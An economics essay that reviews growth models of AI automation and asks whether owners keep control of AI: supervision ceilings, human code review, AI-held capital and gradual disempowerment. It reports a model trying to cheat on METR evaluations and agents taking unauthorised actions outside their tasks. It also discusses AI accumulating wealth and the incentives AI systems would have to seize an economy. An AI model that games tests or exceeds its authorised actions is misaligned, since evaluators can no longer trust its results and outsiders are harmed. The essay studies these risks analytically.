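Tests have shown AI systems diverting capacity towards a proxy score, but not how much capacity they divert. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, reported results for the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often tried to cheat, so the result depended on how METR scored its attempts to cheat.

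| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. According to the trade publication R&D World, the detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had evaluated. Pinter also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, among other models, how much capacity AI agents divert.

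An AI system with the lowest horizon, 11 hours, can take on about a day and a half of a person's work, while one with the highest, 270 hours, could take on nearly seven weeks. A growth forecaster who counted every apparent success would greatly overstate how much human work such a system can replace.

But the results do not measure d. They depend on the number of cheating attempts on certain tasks, not on the computing power those attempts used. A model may also cheat mostly on tasks that it could not have completed honestly, in which case cheating displaces little useful work. And an AI system has more opportunity to optimize for a proxy on an automatically scored test than in a job where a customer will use the result.

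Developers also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions outside their assigned tasks, including the July incident at the software company Hugging Face that Pinter cites as an example of harm to other firms. These disclosures show that diversion happens and can harm outsiders. Without a count of all the work that agents did over the same period, researchers cannot tell from the disclosures whether the diverted share is 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Pinter proposes estimating that share, and how it responds to rewards and prices, as a next step.

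## When keeping control takes human work

In Pinter's model, owners who suspect that their AI systems divert capacity can spend goods to check the work. If AI instead stays under its owners' control only because people direct, check and correct it, people still have to do one essential task, so the growth results for full automation do not apply.

Adding this supervision labour to Restrepo's model means treating it as bottleneck work that no finite amount of compute can replicate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes the same change for physical work and finds that the economy still needs human labour even with unlimited compute.

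### The supervision ceiling

The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers come from no published model. Production needs human supervision and a combination of everything else, including AI work and machines. Let w be the share of all costs that goes to supervision at the start, and s the elasticity of substitution between supervision and everything else. If h is the amount of supervision and x the amount of everything else, both relative to their starting levels, then output relative to its starting level is

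[(1 − w) × x^((s−1)/s) + w × h^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1)).

When s is below one, the exponent (s − 1)/s is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as x grows. Output then approaches

w^(s/(s−1)) × h.

If supervision labour is fixed, h stays at one, and output cannot exceed w^(s/(s−1)) times its starting level. When the elasticity s is 0.5, as in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, this limit is 1/w times the starting level.

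| Elasticity | Ceiling if supervision starts at 2% of costs | Ceiling if it starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 50 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 125,000 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 or more | None | None |

The elasticity matters far more than the cost share. If it is low, AI work is worth little to owners unless someone supervises it, but if it is one or more, owners can always make up for limited supervision with more AI. The value of 0.5 describes ordinary tasks, and the right value for supervision could be quite different.

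An economy growing 30 percent a year is about 50 times as large after 15 years, so a 50-fold ceiling limits explosive growth to about 15 years unless supervision increases.

The supply of human supervision, h, could increase a great deal, because automation frees people to supervise. If workers receive 60 percent of all income, including 2 percent that goes to supervisors, and everyone earns the same, one worker in 30 is a supervisor. Moving all the others into supervision multiplies h by 30 and raises the ceiling on output from 50 to 1,500 times the starting level. Output growing 30 percent a year takes about 28 years to reach that ceiling, so the need for supervision might not stop explosive growth for decades.

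| Everything except supervision | Output, supervision fixed | Supervisors' share of income | Output, 30 times the supervision | Supervisors' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.5 | 17% | 10 | 1% |
| 100 times | 34 | 67% | 96 | 6% |
| 1,000 times | 48 | 95% | 607 | 40% |
| 10,000 times | 50 | 100% | 1,308 | 87% |

Growth slows well before output reaches either ceiling. Supervisors receive a growing share of income, so the labour share does not tend to zero as it does under full automation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives a familiar example of this effect: televisions have become cheap, while health care and child care have become more expensive.

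Restrepo's limit on wages also disappears, because firms cannot replace a supervisor with compute at any price. When everything else has grown a hundredfold and supervision has not grown, a supervisor earns about 1,100 times the starting wage. If everyone has moved into supervision, a supervisor earns about ten times the starting wage. Displaced workers would have good reason to become supervisors if they could do the job.

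### Weak links and slow acceleration

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the same formula for bottlenecks of every kind, which they call weak links. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by only 18 percent if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP and nothing else changed.

If machines did 95 percent of all tasks with infinite productivity and people did the remaining 5 percent, output would rise 20-fold with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and 3.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Their examples include negotiating a delicate business deal and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. They do not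 mention supervising AI, but the calculation is the same for any essential task that only people can do.

US history offers some support for weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if private businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have missed at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines would have helped only with tasks already automated, and the remaining tasks would have held back output. The estimate falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3. It also relies on ChatGPT's assessment of how far firms had automated each task at different dates.

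Two projections show how long a bottleneck can go unnoticed. In one, machines improve relative to workers as fast as they have in US business as a whole, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. For 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether people keep 3 percent of tasks forever or machines eventually take them all. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task.

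An economy could therefore grow for decades without anyone being able to tell whether its need for human supervision is permanent. The number of decades is open to dispute. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than they do and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

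Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that bottlenecks, or "weak links," delay the large gains from AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering could still help someone attack the financial system. Slow growth would therefore be little evidence that supervision was working.

### Verification as the scarce input

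Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a growth model around human verification. They divide work by whether a metric can define success. AI and people can both do measurable work, but only people can do unmeasured work, which consists of steering AI and checking it where no metric applies. Effective labour is

(unmeasured work)^(1−α) × (measurable work)^α,

where α sets the importance of measurable work. AI counts only if people can afford to verify what it does:

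measurable work = human time + v × AI work,

where v is the verifiable share.

Catalini and colleagues write that society's capacity for verification caps the value of AI's output, but their equations impose a weaker limit. Their formula for effective labour has an elasticity of substitution of one, so more verified AI work always raises effective labour, with diminishing returns but no ceiling. If α is 0.5 and AI does all the measurable work, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work raises effective labour tenfold, and a ten-thousandfold increase raises it a hundredfold.

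The model's main contribution is an explanation of why supervision might become scarcer. The cost of verifying a task is

wage × feedback delay / experience.

The feedback delay is the time until a mistake shows up, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a venture capital investment. Experienced people can judge work without waiting for the outcome. They gain this experience from routine work or deliberate practice, and lose a fraction d of it each year. In the long run, their experience settles at

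(time on routine work + time on practice) / d.

Suppose people gain experience by spending half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice. If AI takes over all the routine work, their experience falls to a sixth of its former level, and verification costs six times as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop", because automating entry-level jobs removes the work that trains future experts. The loss of experience also limits how far adding supervisors can raise the supervision ceiling. Thirty times as many supervisors, each with a sixth of the experience, would provide only five times as much supervision, so the ceiling would be 250 times the starting level instead of 1,500 times.

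They also treat alignment as something that people have to maintain. On a scale from zero to one, it settles at

T / (T + η × G),

where T is the share of human time spent on steering and verification, G is the gap between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to verify, and η is the speed at which AI drifts from its owners' intentions. With η equal to 1 and a gap of 0.5, alignment settles at 0.17 if people spend a tenth of their time on this work and at 0.5 if they spend half. If they spend none, it decays to zero. This is a rare attempt to put durability into an equation, but Catalini and colleagues assume the drift and do not estimate it.

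Firms can avoid the ceiling by giving up supervision. AI systems keep working when nobody checks them, but their owners may no longer get what they want. A firm saves more by doing without supervisors as they become scarcer, and in the table above supervisors eventually take most of its income. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for many tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, since much of the harm falls on others. They predict that firms will buy too little verification, whereas firms in Pinter's model may also buy too much.

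The ceiling therefore applies only to output that people supervise. Measured GDP could exceed this ceiling if statisticians counted unsupervised AI work at its market price, even when much of that work did not serve the AI's owners.

### Evidence from software companies

Software development is a good place to look for this bottleneck, because AI already writes much of the code and companies record who checks it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The chief measured productivity by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them.

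The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, although AI use explains only part of the increase. The company's conditions were unusually favourable, with no limits on individual developers' AI use.

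| Code review at the company | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company adopted more code despite a lack of reviewers. Some developers became reviewers, much as displaced workers do in the calculation above, but the load on each reviewer still doubled. The median reviewer continued to write comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about 70 percent while the total tripled.

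This could mean that close human review was less essential than it seemed. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, or become more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study therefore shows that a company can cut back supervision without stopping output, but not whether the company still gets what it wants.

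Other studies also find that human review is declining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. Reviewing AI-written code also seems to take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of human review.

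AI research still takes a good deal of human attention. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

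These figures come from OpenAI's own data, and an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which are probably among the hardest to supervise. The figures also do not separate help from researchers, such as telling an agent where to find a file, from control, such as stopping it from deleting data. More capable agents should need less help, but they might need just as much control.

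### Can AI supervise AI?

The supervision ceiling assumes that only people can supervise AI. If AI could do it as well as people, supervision would become another automated task, the ceiling would disappear, and the AK result would return.

AI could also let each person oversee more AI systems without replacing people completely. If one person can supervise ten AI systems, and each of those supervises ten others, the person indirectly oversees a hundred. Each further layer multiplies that number by ten and, as long as every layer works as intended, raises the ceiling in the same proportion.

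Some supervision can clearly be automated. A program can check a mathematical proof much more easily than anyone can discover it, and a test can show whether code gives the right answer. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as measurable work once a metric captures it. This lowers w, the share of costs that depends on human supervision. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving w doubles the ceiling.

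Cases that no metric covers are harder. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI systems checking other AI systems may create false confidence because they share blind spots. Suppose that AI agents make 100 serious errors and an AI reviewer catches 90. A second, independent reviewer would catch nine of the remaining ten. But if those ten come from a blind spot that all the reviewers share, adding more reviewers won't catch them. Catalini and colleagues represent this as a large increase in the speed of drift, but they do not measure how often AI systems fail together.

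AI reviewers also create some work for people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed developers, finds that 89 percent of respondents check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. It also finds no sign that using AI for review removes the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code, though its correlations cannot show cause and effect.

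People might check a random sample of tasks instead of all of them. A sample of 1,000 is usually enough to measure a failure rate of 5 percent to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether AI does a million tasks or a trillion. The cost of this supervision barely rises as the economy grows, so it need not cap growth. But the sample would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, even if that failure were disastrous. The people checking the sample also need enough experience to judge it correctly.

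The claim that AI can supervise AI relies on the direction part of the control assumption, because the supervising systems must themselves do what their owners intend. Under full automation it also relies on the durability part, that they will keep doing so, because people may no longer be able to tell if they stop. A growth model in which AI does all the supervision therefore assumes that owners control the supervising AI. The software company's stable record under mostly automated review is encouraging, but people there reviewed two thirds of the changes and could reverse any that went wrong.

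## When AI systems hold and reinvest wealth

Appropriation mostly holds in Pinter's model, but it fails if AI systems come to decide how productive assets are used and where the income from them goes. Assets controlled this way are AI-held capital, regardless of who legally owns them. Even a small amount could become important under full automation, because later ownership then depends largely on reinvestment. This reasoning comes from an essay about inequality between people.

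### Why the most patient savers end up with nearly everything

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think this probably wasn't true in the past but probably will be in the future.

Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital and labour have been complements. As the rich buy more lorries per driver, each lorry earns less and each driver earns more, so workers get part of the benefit. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports this view for the United States. Once AI can drive, each new lorry comes with its own driver, so wages stop correcting the inequality and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

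Those owners are a small group. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from zero, where everyone has the same amount, to one, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved the same fraction, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, the Gini coefficient for income after full automation would settle at a level such as 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

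If some people save more than others, inequality keeps growing. In the benchmark economy, a family's wealth grows by 15 percent a year if it saves 50 percent of its income, and by 19 percent if it saves 60 percent. If two such families start out equally rich, the one that saves more is 55 times as rich as the other after a century. A family that squanders its fortune stays poor, because under full automation its children have no valuable labour to sell, whereas today they could work their way back up.

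How fast wealth grows depends on investment returns as well as saving. Large investors may have access to better investments, and some people take risks more skilfully than others. The Kelly rule is to stake the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of one's wealth. If everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time. Trammell and Patel also expect owners to set up trusts that limit their heirs' spending. Because slower spending leaves more to reinvest, they expect a growing share of income to go to foundations that spend slowly. American law generally requires foundations to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

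### Entrepreneurs that somebody owns

New companies currently work against this concentration of wealth. Founders and early employees own much of a company while it grows fastest, so existing investors do not receive all the new wealth. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover in who holds wealth to end when "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

That clause contains the whole assumption that owners keep control of their AI. An entrepreneur decides what to make, whom to deal with and when to sell. Founders get large stakes today partly because investors cannot judge or run the business without them. The owner of an AI entrepreneur would depend on its knowledge at least as much, yet the essay assigns all the proceeds to the owner. It also assumes that this arrangement survives inheritance, so that a great-granddaughter who has never read a balance sheet would still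 receive the profits of a company that AI systems founded, manage and audit.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the essay's conclusion follows from its premises, provided that one adds several the essay leaves unstated. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists these among them:

- The world goes on supporting human life, and people thrive in it.
- People remain the main owners of capital.
- People control their own decisions and invest sensibly, although AI systems are far more capable than they are.
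- Everyone respects private property indefinitely and on any scale.

He emphasizes the question of who owns capital, arguing that the best returns would go to AI systems told to seek them. If the law lets AI systems own capital, he argues, they will end up with all of it. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but not AI systems. He also doesn't expect property rights to last merely because they exist now. Governments and rivals have often taken wealth from rich groups with little power, and Trammell and Patel themselves propose heavy taxes on capital.

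Mowshowitz's point about ownership applies the essay's conclusion that the most patient owner ends up with nearly everything. That conclusion does not depend on the owner being human, so it implies that an AI system that saved more than any person would end up with that wealth instead of the heirs.

### A foundation that no person controls

In February 2026, Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, criticised economists' work on advanced AI more broadly. He asked modellers to say whether AI systems in their models own capital, how the models treat AI consumption, and what system of government goes with the economy they describe. He argues that if AI systems own capital and have goals, their spending should probably count as consumption.

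Kulveit also doubts that people's preferences would stay independent. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants, often just by pointing out consequences, and AI systems far more capable than adults might influence them in the same way. An owner could then keep every legal right over her money and still spend it as an AI system had led her to. He also points out that property is often a database entry, which has value only while a state is able and willing to enforce it.

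Supporters of the essay could answer that all this describes misaligned AI or failing institutions. One commenter who said roughly that thought Trammell should have stated that he was assuming a very good solution to alignment and the survival of law and markets, but saw no need for a list of ten assumptions.

Kulveit replied with a hypothetical case. A rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge because he trusts them more than people to keep to its mission. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests the income. The founder may later change his mind, but by then no person has a say in how it is run. The AI systems do exactly what he asked, so they are not misaligned in the usual sense. Yet none of the income goes to people, and if the wealth of such foundations outgrows everyone else's, people as a group end up with almost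 no capital income.

In this case, the direction part of the control assumption holds, at least as the founder understood it when he signed the papers, but the appropriation part fails. Trammell and Patel already expect slow-spending foundations to grow faster than other owners and AI to make commitments easier to keep. The only other step the case needs is to let AI systems serve as the trustees.

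In national accounts, such a foundation resembles a foreign investor. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, calculate a country's income by subtracting the earnings of capital and AI that foreigners own. They note that the same subtraction works for income that goes to autonomous AI, because it doesn't matter to the country's residents who else receives the money. The world as a whole has no foreigners, though, so any income that AI-held capital earns and keeps is missing from humanity's total income.

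Trammell and Patel can fairly say that their essay has a limited scope. They say they want to explore what follows from Piketty's account of inequality in an economy where capital drives growth, and that they will not take up every other consequence of advanced AI. Another commenter argued that predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share hold even if AI systems consume and influence what people want. That is largely right, because those results come from the production function, but the prediction about who inherits the economy is much less likely to hold under those conditions.

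The number of assumptions also matters less than Kulveit suggests. He calculates that ten uncertain assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be right, all hold in only 0.6 percent of cases, but this treats them as independent. If most of them depend on alignment and the survival of institutions, as the first commenter thought, there are effectively two assumptions, and both hold in 36 percent of cases. The foundation shows that even then a third assumption is needed, about whose purposes aligned AI serves.

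### Two owners in the benchmark economy

A simple calculation shows how quickly ownership could shift. It is an illustration that extends the benchmark economy, and its numbers come from no published model. People own 99 units of capital and AI systems hold 1. People still save 50 percent of their income, so their capital grows by 15 percent a year. AI systems earn the same return but save 95 percent, so theirs grows by

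0.95 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.33,

or 33 percent a year.

| Year | Human-owned capital | AI-held capital | Human share | Growth of total output | Human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% | 15.2% | 20 |
| 10 | 444 | 27 | 94% | 16.0% | 89 |
| 20 | 1,988 | 735 | 73% | 19.9% | 398 |
| 30 | 8,912 | 19,930 | 31% | 27.4% | 1,782 |
| 40 | 39,939 | 540,365 | 7% | 31.8% | 7,988 |

AI-held capital makes up half of the total after about 25 years. Before then, a statistician would see little wrong, since people still own 94 percent of all capital after ten years. Growth speeds up throughout because a rising share of income goes to AI systems, which reinvest almost all of it. Growth reaches the explosive threshold after about 34 years, which a forecaster who looked only at total output would count as a success, but by then people own only a sixth of the capital.

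Human consumption is almost the same as in the benchmark economy, at 398 instead of 402 in year 20. In an AK economy, one owner's saving does not lower another's return, so people lose only the income from the one unit of capital they never owned. They still become much richer, although their share of total wealth falls towards zero.

People could protect their share by saving more. If they saved 87.5 percent of their income, their capital would grow by 30 percent a year, and AI-held capital would take about 153 years to reach half of the total. But human consumption would start at 5 instead of 20 and take about nine years to catch up with its original path. To keep their share permanently, people would have to save 95 percent, as the AI systems do, so competition would determine how much they could consume even though they still owned most of the economy.

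Human consumption keeps rising only if people also keep receiving the income from their capital and no fixed resource they need becomes too expensive. If people and AI systems spend the same fraction of their income on renting land, each group gets land in proportion to its income, so by year 40 people use 7 percent of it. They have 400 times as many manufactured goods as at the start but perhaps not enough farmland. Landowners would collect high rents and could refuse to let their land, but tenants would have neither option. Trammell and Patel put the share of income that goes to natural resources at about 5 percent today and expect it to approach 100 percent if technology matures and robot factories fill the world. Saving would then no longer make everyone richer, and people with a small share of the resources could have very little in absolute terms.

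The assumption that AI systems save 95 percent is the most speculative part of the example. In a later interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel argues that agents that prefer to accumulate wealth will come to control more of the economy than agents that prefer to consume it, even if only a few prefer accumulation at first. Imas objects that people usually tire of accumulating, and points to the great industrialists of the past, who built libraries. Trammell answers that some people do want unlimited wealth, and that the main reason they have not taken over the economy is that their heirs or foundations spent the money.

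Selection can operate even if only a minority of AI systems save heavily. If AI systems held 10 units of capital and nine belonged to systems that saved no more than people do, the remaining unit would still grow as it does in the table, unless something such as a tax, a spending rule or a general shortage of resources stopped it from compounding.

### How AI systems could get their first capital

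The example begins with AI systems already holding 1 percent. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by the blogger Beren, explains how they might acquire it peacefully. It compares human owners to the European aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the land and much of the political power but still lost its dominant position.

He gives five reasons to expect something similar:

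- New kinds of capital appear, as factories once did, and today's owners may hold the wrong kind.
- Investors cannot buy a slice of everything, because much of the growth occurs in new companies that no index fund covers.
- Owners cannot charge every user exactly what an asset is worth to him. A landlord who knew farming but not manufacturing might let a field to a factory at little more than the farm rent, and the manufacturer kept the difference.
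- Whatever newcomers keep, they can reinvest, which dilutes the original owners.
- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so control can pass to them before ownership does.

Beren says that even if newcomers capture only 1 percent of value in each round, the incumbents' share must eventually vanish. This is mathematically correct, but how long it takes depends almost entirely on what newcomers do with the money. As another illustration, suppose AI systems start with nothing in the benchmark economy and keep 1 percent of the income from human-owned capital each year.

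| What AI systems do with the money | Time until they hold half of all capital |
|---|---|
| Spend all of it each year | Never |
| Save 50 percent, as people do | About 350 years |
| Save 95 percent | About 21 years |
| Save 95 percent, but receive new money only in the first year | About 31 years |

These figures bear on Hanson's argument that agency losses stay in proportion to the work that owners delegate. The loss here stays at exactly 1 percent, and human consumption in year 20 is only 5 percent lower than without it, at 382 instead of 402. So Hanson would be right that owners still gain from using AI, but they would own less than half of all capital soon after year 20. Stopping the loss after a year delays that point by only a decade, which suggests that detecting small losses early is less useful than recovering what AI systems have already kept.

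Readers of Beren's essay disagreed about the historical comparison. Some pointed out that many descendants of European nobles are still rich, and others replied that revolution and land reform had wiped out most of that class. Beren thinks people would probably live much better than today, just as a moderately rich person now has medicines and travel that no medieval lord had.

A more serious reply came from a reader who thought people would keep most capital if they had a solution to alignment that reduced competitiveness only slightly. Every manager would then be fully devoted to enriching the owners, and the owners could draw on the managers' knowledge. This would stop the leak and remove the conflict between managers and shareholders, but it wouldn't change the case of the philanthropist's foundation, whose managers are fully devoted to a purpose that enriches no one.

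### Losing control without a takeover

The two-owner example assumes that courts and governments keep protecting human property when people own only 7 percent of capital. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why that protection might not last, even if no AI system ever plans to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people today. People steer both deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because neither works without them. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so people supply most of the effort and most of the demand. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important safeguard, and easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

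AI removes human control gradually, through decisions that each make sense to whoever makes them. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that let AI make faster decisions. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI will soon have. Income moves to AI-run businesses, which use some of it to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

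Full automation would also change how much a government depends on its citizens. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work, and a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If 95 percent of its revenue came from data centres, it would lose little by ignoring its citizens, and AI could also replace the officials and police officers who might once have refused its orders. Citizens would therefore lose political and economic influence at the same time, and could not easily use either to win back the other.

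In this account, durability fails after direction and appropriation may both have held for years. They hold because people still do enough of the work for companies and governments to need them, but the automation that makes the economy grow then removes this protection. As with diversion, human-owned capital in the benchmark economy would stop growing only when its owners lost 75 percent of its income, so protection could weaken substantially without their wealth falling.

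Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy, as in the table of two owners. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction.

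Their case for the direction of this change is stronger than their case for its speed. The incentives they describe are familiar, but they do not estimate how far human participation must fall before institutions stop responding to people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while human institutions lose control. This objection is strongest during the transition, when a country whose courts, schools and power grid were deteriorating might be unable to keep building better AI, giving people time to react. Once AI ran the whole supply chain, there would be less reason to expect the decline of human institutions to interrupt progress.

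Trammell and Patel discuss an earlier version of this argument, which holds that industrial workers won the vote because the economy needed them and would lose it once they were no longer needed. They reply that political power can also come from the ability to do damage. Many people may keep that ability, and AI may spread it more widely, such as by helping people make biological weapons. They think that with some imagination, a society could preserve enough shared power for everyone to have a say, just as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to a gym.

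Kulveit finds this unconvincing. A biological weapon mainly threatens people, so it gives little leverage over a state that runs on machines. If it did give leverage, the state would have a reason to keep its population small and closely watched. Trammell's later interview with Patel also counts against the essay's optimism. He says there that once an AI-run political system is much more efficient than the alternatives, it will probably out-compete them. A democracy that kept people in charge would have to survive that competition, and widely shared power to do harm would not make it more efficient.

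### Property and contract rights for AI systems

Some writers want the law to give AI systems property rights. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have argued that property and contract rights would make conflict between AI systems and people less attractive. Mowshowitz mentions a similar proposal by Guive Assadi to give AI systems a stake in the legal system. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status may encourage advanced AI systems to cooperate.

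Suppose, again only for illustration, that AI systems could try to seize the whole economy, that the fight would destroy half of it, and that they would lose everything if they failed. If they own nothing, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success. If they own 10 percent, it is worthwhile only if they think their chance of success is above 20 percent, and if they own half, it is never worthwhile. The wealth they expect to have later also matters. AI systems that hold 1 percent of all capital and save 95 percent of their income can expect to hold 93 percent in 40 years without breaking any law.

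So the rights prevent conflict largely by giving AI systems what they might otherwise take by force. This could still be a good deal for people, since human consumption rises about 400-fold over the same 40 years, but it is a bad one for anyone who wants people to keep deciding what the economy is for. The calculation also assumes that AI systems care about wealth and about losing it, which no legal reform can guarantee.

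Rights for AI systems would not necessarily protect human property either. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems might respect one another's claims while jointly taking what people own. They would have less to gain from this as the human share of capital shrinks. In year 40 of the example, seizing everything that people own would add only about 7 percent to AI-held capital, so even modest losses from conflict would outweigh the gain. By then, however, those losses would have to come from something other than human resistance, such as damage to trust among AI systems.

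How far each proposal reduces the human share depends on what AI systems may own and what they may do with it. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes furthest, proposing that AI systems have legal personhood and inalienable ownership of their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and of the computing resources they need to exist. Under full automation, computers are a large part of the capital stock, so this could hand over far more than 1 percent at the outset. The paper leaves open how to count AI systems that can be copied. If every copy had a claim to the machine it runs on, an investor who bought a data centre and filled it with AI systems might no longer own the computers.

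A narrower approach lets AI systems make contracts without keeping what they earn. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes "legal actorship without legal personhood", under which an AI agent could sign a contract while a person or company received the payment. This addresses part of a dilemma Mowshowitz raises, which is that AI systems will find it hard to do business if they cannot own anything. The arrangement leaves the human share intact but gives an AI agent no reward for honoring its contracts. Gabriel Weil, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that trusted human intermediaries hold contractual rights for the AI system's benefit, which would reward the system without making it an owner.

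In the earlier calculation, AI systems that received 1 percent of the income from human-owned capital and spent it each year never accumulated anything, while those that reinvested it held half of all capital after 21 years. A right to be paid therefore reduces the human share much less than a right to invest does. Intermediaries help only if they control the investments. If they must follow an AI system's instructions, the assets they hold are still AI-held capital, even if a human is the named owner. A ban on reinvestment would also be hard to define, because an AI system that spends its earnings on more computing power for itself is both consuming and investing.

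One reader of Beren's essay argued that sufficiently sophisticated AI agents may deserve a part in controlling the future, much as children do. On that view, a growth model should include the welfare of AI systems as well as that of people, and a falling human share of capital would not in itself be a loss. It would still matter whether AI systems have interests at all, and whether there is reason to promote the interests of those that accumulate wealth fastest.

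## Taxes and transfers when control is partial

Economists who expect full automation usually propose to share its gains through taxes and transfers. The two best-known transfers are universal basic income (UBI), an equal and unconditional payment to everyone, and universal basic capital (UBC), which gives everyone a stake in companies or machines. Either would help people who own no capital. If AI systems hold wealth themselves, taxes could also recover some of it for people, provided governments can still collect those taxes.

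### From taxing wages to taxing capital

Governments rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output:

labour share / (1 + ε × labour share),

where ε measures how much more people work when their take-home pay rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output at a labour share of 60 percent, but less than 10 percent at a labour share of 10 percent. All taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP in the United States. Labour taxes alone could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29 percent.

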